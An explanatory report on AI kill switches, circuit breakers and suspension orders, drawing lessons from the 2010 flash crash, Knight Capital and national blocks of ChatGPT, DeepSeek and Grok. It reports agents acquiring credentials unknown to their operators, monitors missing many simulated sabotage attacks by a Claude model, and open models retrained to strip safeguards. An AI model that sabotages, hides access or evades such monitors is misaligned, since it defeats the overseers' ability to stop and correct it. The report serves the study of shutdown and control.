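# Kill switches and circuit breakers for AI services: what an immediate shutdown can and cannot prevent

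## What can be switched off, and what happens when it is

An AI kill switch is a way to stop an AI model or service immediately, whether the company behind it decides to or a government orders it to. The idea comes from refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions turn dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, uses the term for anything that can rapidly interrupt an AI system during a harmful incident. Members of the US Congress and the governor of California have proposed requiring such switches, and some of the proposals would let officials order their use.

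AI has no equivalent of the main switch that can cut power to every machine in a factory. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. How difficult a shutdown is depends on where the model runs and who holds a copy of it.

### How a hosted AI service works

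A trained AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units in a network. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can then run the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

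Most users reach a model through a hosted service. The provider, meaning the company that develops a model or offers it to others, keeps the weights on servers and sells access. A request goes from a user's account through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests. On many services, a smaller AI system called a safety classifier then checks the request and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Otherwise, the request goes to the data-centre chips that hold the weights and compute an answer. A second classifier may check the answer before the service returns it.

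An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, repeats this loop. The model outputs an instruction to a software tool, such as a command to run code or open a web page, and the next request includes the result.

Providers also sell their models through cloud companies, which complicates any shutdown. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs other companies' models in dedicated accounts inside its own network, which the model providers cannot enter. A provider that wants its model stopped there presumably has to get Amazon to do it.

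### The levels of shutdown

The narrowest stop closes a single account. The provider can do this manually or have its software do it automatically. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's usage policy moves from slowing a customer down to suspending and then terminating the account. Business customers can also stop their own use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. Everyone else's service continues, but the misuse may well continue too if the person opens a new account or goes to a competitor. The provider may also have trouble picking out the right person. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that someone who reaches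 the model through another company's app is harder to identify than a paying customer.

One level up, the provider withdraws a feature but leaves the model running. It can remove web browsing or tool use, cap the number of requests per hour, or stop customers from training their own variants. The provider can change an existing cap quickly, but needs time to build and test a new filter. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly cap, users find that long-running agents have become practical, and some use them for espionage and political destabilisation. The company restores the cap for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. The restored cap would have little effect on ordinary chat.

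Shutting down a whole model is blunter but can still be fast. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it made things up. In June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time and announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was removing two models for all users while keeping its other models available. O'Brien and colleagues observe that Tay and Galactica had not had time to be built into other people's products. A model that has been on sale for months may be part of hospital software or in use in a power company's control room, and removing it can itself cause harm.

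The next level up is the whole service, including every model and every channel. The provider can close its own app and API quickly if it controls the servers. Copies at cloud resellers need the resellers' cooperation, and models that staff use internally keep running unless someone stops those too. Ansari includes ending the entire platform in his definition of an off-switch, and he rates the off-switch as deployable today against ordinary users and with a cooperative operator. But the procedures he cites from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly concern suspending customers or retiring models with notice, rather than closing everything in an emergency.

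The last option is to act at the data centre. Its operator can disconnect anything from one chip to the whole building, network companies can cut its links, and a utility can cut its power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) places cutting grid power last in a sequence of six responses because it is the most costly and least precise. The paper found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. Cutting grid power might not shut the data centre down either. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Shutting down the whole building would also cut off its other customers, and the same model could keep running in another building.

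Whoever orders a stop therefore needs to know several things first. Feldgoise and colleagues list the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

### What stays out of reach

All of these levels depend on someone who controls the running model and is willing to stop it. No one is in that position for an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists a host's powers to monitor and limit use, revoke access, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, and treats each as lost for every downloaded copy. Anyone who downloads a copy can also remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically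 to disable safeguards.

Developers can still look for indirect signs of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watching for similar abuse on hosted models and scanning for modified versions that people offer publicly. These checks may reveal a pattern of misuse, but they don't give the developer a way to stop it.

A provider can also lose control of closed weights if thieves copy them or if it licenses them to run on hardware that others control. Colgan and colleagues base their main scenario on such a licence, which governs what the customer may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a copy can run at many more sites than could have produced it, including smaller and less visible ones.

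A shutdown cannot recall answers that have already left the server. If a user has saved working attack code, it will still work after the model is shut down. Saved answers can also be used to transfer some of the model's ability to another model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

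Stopping inference prevents an agent from taking further actions but doesn't undo those it has already taken, which may include sending a message, moving money or creating an account on someone else's computer. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about. Such a credential stays valid until the owner of the system it gives access to discovers and cancels it.

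### Kill switches and circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a temporary halt or limit that triggers at a preset threshold, usually with rules for restarting. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading after steep price falls. AI researchers also use the name for an unrelated training method, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024).

In practice, kill switches and circuit breakers differ in when people make the decision. With a kill switch, someone has to judge during an incident, often with poor information, that things are bad enough to stop the service, and someone later has to judge that it is safe to resume. With a circuit breaker, people decide beforehand what will trigger a stop and usually also what will allow the service to resume. A suspension order, a binding instruction from an authority to stop or restrict a service, is closer to a kill switch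 and may or may not have an end date.

Some arrangements fall between a manual kill switch and an automatic circuit breaker. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages staff when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Unless staff can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default when staff are unsure, as with a circuit breaker, but they still have to do it themselves. Axios reported that OpenAI's stated aim is to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

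O'Brien and colleagues want both automatic and manual triggers. Automatic triggers suit failures that happen faster than people can react, and they make it harder for a company to justify ignoring its own rule. Manual triggers cover whatever the thresholds miss, including any harm that nobody thought to measure.

### How much harm a stop prevents

A small model helps to separate the speed of a shutdown from the speed of detection. Suppose someone begins to misuse a service on day 0. The provider detects the misuse on day D and stops it S days later. Left alone, it would have run until day T, doing h units of harm a day. After the stop, a share d of the harm moves to another service. Then:

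Harm prevented = (1 − d) × h × (T − D − S)

The last bracket is the number of days of misuse that the stop prevents. If detection and stopping are not both complete before day T, the stop prevents none of the misuse.

The numbers in this table are invented. The first row uses h = 10, T = 60, D = 40, S = 1 and d = 0.5, and each later row changes one of these values. Without any stop, the harm would be 600 units.

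| Case | Harm before the stop | Harm that moves elsewhere | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected on day 40, stopped a day later | 410 | 95 | 95 |
| Instant stop (S = 0) | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Detected on day 10 (D = 10) | 110 | 245 | 245 |
| No other service to move to (d = 0) | 410 | 0 | 190 |
| Slow stop (S = 15) | 550 | 25 | 25 |

Making the stop instant adds 5 units to the first row's 95, while detecting the misuse on day 10 adds 150. Each day saved adds 5 units, whether the provider saves it in detection or in the stop. Earlier detection adds more here only because the example has 40 days of delay in detection and one day in the stop. Where a stop takes 15 days, perhaps because a court has to rule first, cutting that to one day adds 70 units. Whether better monitoring helps more than a faster switch therefore depends on where the delay is.

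There is some reason to expect it in detection. Anthropic tested its monitoring for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitors caught only eight of the attacks in every one of the ten trials. Half of the attacks went unnoticed in all ten, and an unnoticed attack has no day D.

The formula omits the harm to legitimate users, which a full calculation would subtract. Suspending a popular model disrupts their work every day it is offline, whereas closing one abusive account doesn't affect them. A suspension also hurts the provider, which is why Vermeer doubts that companies would use a switch even if it were easy to build.

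Harm also rarely builds up at a steady rate. A data thief may do most of the damage in the first hour, so a stop on day 2 prevents much less harm than the formula implies. A fraud that grows as it spreads does most of its damage late, so a stop prevents more than the formula implies.

Averages over weeks leave out the single fast catastrophe, and this is their most serious omission. Suppose an agent is three hours away from disabling a hospital network and the provider notices after one hour. A shutdown that takes an hour would prevent all of the harm, while one that takes a day would prevent none of it. Such cases are the best argument for having a switch ready in advance, and they are also the reason nuclear plants have emergency shutdowns.

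### Four questions for any shutdown

The formula has no term for what people learn, although that affects whether the harm returns with the service. Four questions cover both sides of a shutdown:

1. What did it stop?
2. What harm had already happened, carried on or moved elsewhere?
3. What did anyone learn about the cause?
4. What allowed the service to return?

Answering the third question usually depends on usage records (stored prompts, outputs, tool actions, account details and system logs) and on having people whose job is to read them. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it paused an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, after monitoring showed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. Staff turned this behaviour into new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. OpenAI based its answer to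 the fourth question on its answer to the third. A service can also be restored with the original fault still in place, because a deadline has passed or because customers want it back.

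## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

US stock exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Regulators have since published detailed accounts of what happened when halts triggered and when a firm could not stop its own software. The two best-documented cases are the flash crash of 2010 and the 2012 software failure at the broker Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

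### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 pm, one investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, put their value at over $4 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as other sellers pushed the volume up.

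In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 pm, the E-mini's price fell more than 5%. CME's system then automatically halted trading and restarted it five seconds later. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one batch of these sales can push the price low enough to set off the next. To guard against this cascade, the system stops matching orders when the next trades would take the price outside a permitted range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

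Shares kept falling. They traded on many competing venues, and the pause in Chicago applied to none of them. Chilton describes how arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, moved to other venues and spread the disruption within minutes. Many trading firms' own systems also paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm, but together they removed buyers from the market. In about 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the largest fall was just over 9%. After 2:30 pm, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

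Most prices had recovered by 3 pm, but regulators took nearly five months to explain what had happened. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, issued a preliminary report after twelve days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*) and a final report on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). For the first report, staff analysed more than 19 billion traded shares and quotes for over 7,800 securities, covering each exchange and each millisecond of the day. Euromoney's *FX comment* summarised the result as that buyers had disappeared and automatic sell orders had been triggered, and called it "not very illuminating".

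Futures trading was easier to study because CME had every E-mini order in one audit trail. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of that data, found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, traded the same way on 6 May as on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. Over 80% of US retail financial advisers surveyed that June named computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility.

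Even a complete record of orders shows only what each firm sent to the market, not the code that sent it or what the trader intended. The 2010 report on the crash did not identify Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015, US authorities charged him with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

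### The Consolidated Audit Trail

For shares, investigators had no single record to consult. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the rule to create one, describes regulators piecing together data from systems with different formats and contents. Some covered only completed trades and omitted the time, while others didn't show that two orders came from the same customer. The SEC proposed the new database, known as the CAT, on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. The speed suggests that staff were already working on the idea, though the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* attributes the proposal to the agency's experience of the crash. The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012).

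The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) tracks each order in US shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. Brokers and exchanges report the order's time, price and size, any changes to it, and each firm that handled it, and software links these reports into one history. The SEC had wanted reports in real time, but after the industry objected, it gave firms until 8 am on the next trading day. The CAT can therefore help to explain a crash afterwards, but not to stop one under way.

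The Consolidated Audit Trail was not fully working until July 2024, 14 years after the flash crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the agency had expected the system to cost $55.8 million a year, but its initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion events in 2024. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how the industry should share the cost.

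The other dispute is over privacy. The original plan would have stored customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020 and most of the rest in 2025, then made the changes permanent in January 2026. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across brokers using a code, but they have to ask the broker for the name. Some critics were still dissatisfied. Peirce (2026), in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, called the system "troubled and troubling" and asked the SEC to rethink financial surveillance more broadly. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes the head of the American Securities Association, who called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

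On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed running the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would continue to report substantially the same trade data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives a comment deadline of 25 January 2027 and says that firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Without such a rule, investigators could not reliably tell which of two firms acted first. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, had asked for the takeover in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, but warned the agency not to shift costs onto SIFMA's members. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) expected the transition to last until late 2027.

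### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the firm's failure back to code it had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split each incoming order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop sending these smaller orders once the incoming order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which could still run but would now keep sending orders after the incoming order was filled.

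In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but the technician installing the new code missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 am on 1 August, when an internal system began sending e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg. The router generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders.

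Senior staff at Knight noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders. The account also held positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing positions came from. The firm's main monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

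Technicians therefore searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

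This is one of the strongest cases for a fast kill switch. Staff saw the positions almost at once, so the delay in the earlier formula for harm prevented was mostly the time taken to stop the router. If the router traded at an even rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have prevented eight-ninths of the trades. Disconnecting it also required no diagnosis, whereas the attempted repair depended on a correct one. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

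Better oversight would have helped even more. The SEC concluded that either a second check of the installation or proper monitoring of the e-mails could have prevented the whole loss. Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

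### Rules for stopping a firm's own software

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they go out and block those that look erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

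Knight's compliance department listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate saying that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, without saying that it did comply. In October 2013, about 14 months after the event, the SEC announced a $12 million settlement, its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and incident procedures.

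The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, which has applied since 2018, more explicitly requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one strategy's orders without cancelling the rest. Its monitoring must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem.

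Cancelling waiting orders would have done little to help Knight, because its orders were turning into trades almost immediately. The standard also requires firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy, which fits Knight's case better. Once the algorithm reaches the limit, the system shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

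### Market-wide breakers and whether they calm trading

After the flash crash, US regulators lowered the thresholds for halting the whole stock market and added a separate breaker for individual shares. The main triggers now are:

| Trigger | What happens | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 down 7% from the previous day's close | All US share trading halts, unless it is 3:25 pm or later | After 15 minutes |
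| S&P 500 down 13% | The same | After 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 down 20%, at any time | Trading ends for the day | Next trading day |
| A large company's share price stuck for 15 seconds at a limit, usually 5% from its recent average | Trading in that share halts | After five minutes, normally |

None of these restarts requires anyone to know why prices fell. The halt is meant to give people time to check their positions and buyers time to come in.

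Research on whether trading halts calm markets is mixed. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared halts in individual shares with similar periods when trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than in the comparison cases, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The halts had not calmed trading, though the exchange had imposed them because of news or a shortage of buyers in one share, not a general panic.

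The prospect of a halt can also make a fall worse. If traders expect the market to close at a certain price, they have a reason to sell before it gets there. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, for example, China introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on its first day and again three days later, within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended the breaker. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the first pause had good reason to sell at once. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which a breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they approach the threshold.

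The US market hit its 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never reached the next threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it. Still, the wider gap between the US thresholds may partly explain why the US outcome differed from China's.

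### How far the comparison with AI services goes

Of these cases, Knight is the closest to a malfunctioning AI agent. Its software acted faster than its staff could diagnose the problem, and each action took effect in a system that other people used. An automatic limit on the router would have stopped the software sooner. The same kind of limit could work for an AI agent when the dangerous behaviour can be measured, for example by money spent, accounts created or commands sent per minute.

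Misuse of an AI service by a person seldom produces a single number that could trigger a halt, as a share index does. The index combines millions of trades into one public figure, and a 7% fall can be measured without knowing its cause. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with malicious code may send fewer requests than an ordinary programmer, and the requests may look much the same. The provider has to judge what the person intends, and a safety classifier will miss some misuse and flag some legitimate requests. If the provider sets the threshold low enough to catch most misuse, it will also halt a lot of legitimate work.

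Markets also have exchanges that can enforce a halt. CME could stop trading in the E-mini because the contract traded nowhere else, and US stock exchanges all halt on the same market-wide signal. Even so, the flash crash spread to venues that CME's pause did not cover. AI providers have no common signal, so a block by one does not apply at the others.

A timed restart suits a panic, which may pass by itself, but it doesn't fix a fault. Knight's router would have been just as faulty after 15 minutes, and an AI model with a working jailbreak would still be vulnerable. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades of the flash crash afterwards, because they had a record of each one and the authority to reverse it. An AI provider can't reverse an answer, even with a full record of it.

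## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and later national blocks

A national regulator can order a foreign chatbot's provider to stop serving people in its country, or order local internet companies to block the service. It can't pause the chatbot itself the way an exchange pauses trading, because it doesn't run the system. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop handling the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and three Asian governments blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in early 2026.

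### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial credit card details. The Garante learned of this from the press and opened an investigation.

Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Processing includes storing a user's account details or prompts, so OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT in Italy without it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI responded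 by blocking users in Italy.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case, lists four concerns besides the bug: OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, it had no legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and the service did not check users' ages even though it was meant for people over 13.

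None of these problems was new at the end of March, and OpenAI had fixed the bug on the day it found it. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer whose comments appear in a mailing-list exchange with Benedetto (2023), objected that the order gave no reasons for its extraordinary urgency. The authority's president had signed the order alone, under a procedure for cases that cannot wait for the board to meet. The board ratified it on 8 April.

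### What OpenAI changed to return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and the two sides spoke by video two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training
- show users that notice before they registered or logged back in
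- let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained elsewhere
- let them have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let users object to training on their conversations
- ask all users in Italy for their age

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign by 15 May. It also had to propose a stronger age check by 31 May and start using it by 30 September.

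ChatGPT returned on 28 April with limited changes (Chan, 2023). The age check relied on whatever date of birth the user entered. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements, and in the meantime offered an email address and a form for requests. The Garante did not require it to retrain its models or remove anyone's data from them. But OpenAI made its form for objections and deletions available to users across Europe, so the Italian order had some effect abroad.

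The two remaining conditions, a public campaign and age checks, caused more trouble. OpenAI gave a newspaper interview and placed advertisements in two papers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected that this was not the campaign it had ordered. OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, for the age checks, and Yoti's options included estimating a user's age from a selfie. By then ChatGPT was already back, and the Garante would have needed a new urgent order to take it offline again.

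### What the investigation found, and what became of the fine

The Garante learned on 19 May, three weeks after ChatGPT's return, that the bug had affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI gave the number in reply to questions the Garante had sent on 4 April. The company had reported the breach to Ireland's data protection authority on 23 March, and said it had assumed the Irish authority would pass the report on. In a later reply, OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources.

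The Garante obtained this information under a separate GDPR power to demand answers, which it could have used without limiting the service. The suspension may have made OpenAI cooperate more quickly, but the Garante learned nothing about the breach from the block itself.

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Rome's civil court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority, even for violations that had already ended. It did not rule on whether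 OpenAI had broken the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, argues that this leaves a gap because the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish office. The Garante's decision is no longer on the regulator's website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The judgment undermines urgent suspensions less. The court noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. An authority might therefore be able to stop a service quickly but have to leave the final decision to another country.

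### The effect on software developers

Suspending ChatGPT also stopped its legitimate uses. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied one such use, programming, through the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, both in Italy and in Austria, France and Spain. If activity in Italy would otherwise have changed as it did in the other countries, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the ban.

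Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of Italian developers' output, but they resolved fewer issues (logged bugs or tasks). The share of users who closed an issue on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 1.4%.

Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The improvement in quality remained significant after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes, but two of their three measures of quantity did not. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that the beginners couldn't recognise as faulty, but accept that it may only have been a distraction.

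*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a more alarming result. It examined about 8,000 users and found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban. That figure covered only software releases, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The likelihood of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to the effect of the ban.

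Four days is too short to show whether projects slowed down later. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most productivity, which is the opposite of the earlier finding. The longer period also leaves more time for an unrelated change in one country to affect the results. Neither study covers uses of ChatGPT outside public software projects.

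### Getting round the block

OpenAI had blocked connections from Italy, but people could make their connection appear to come from another country, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries to estimate how many tried. On the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points above their expected level on an index from 0 to 100, and they averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

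These figures show that people looked for ways around the block, but not how many succeeded. The economists had no daily data on VPN use, and many employers ban VPNs on work computers. Developers also had legal alternatives. GitHub's coding assistant, which used OpenAI's technology, remained available, as did other companies' chatbots, whose handling of personal data the order did not cover.

### DeepSeek

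In January 2025, millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's app within days. The Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. According to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the day it received this reply, the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened an investigation.

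Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* reports that DeepSeek's website still worked after its app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores. The Garante cited the working website as evidence that the companies were offering their service in Italy. OpenAI had wanted to return to the Italian market and had negotiated, but DeepSeek did not accept that the Garante had any authority over it, which left the regulator with much less leverage.

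Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) also limits the order to data processing within the DeepSeek service. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, under a licence that let anyone use and modify them. Microsoft added R1 to its own cloud service the day before the Italian order. The full model needs powerful servers, but DeepSeek had also trained smaller models on R1's outputs and released them, and some of these smaller models run on a laptop.

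An Italian company could therefore keep using R1 on its own computers without sending any data to DeepSeek in China. That may have been an improvement for the Garante, which was concerned with what happened to people's data. If its concern had been dangerous answers from the model, blocking the app would not have stopped local copies from producing them.

### Grok and sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in revealing clothes. Many of the pictures showed women who had not agreed to this, and some showed children. On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers.

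Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices and found their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines announced a block later that week. None of the three countries blocked X itself, and The Guardian reported that Grok was still responding to accounts registered in Malaysia several days after the ban.

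On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also promised to block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. The Philippines restored access on 21 January, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, each citing the company's changes or commitments. Indonesia restored access on the condition that the company continued to comply.

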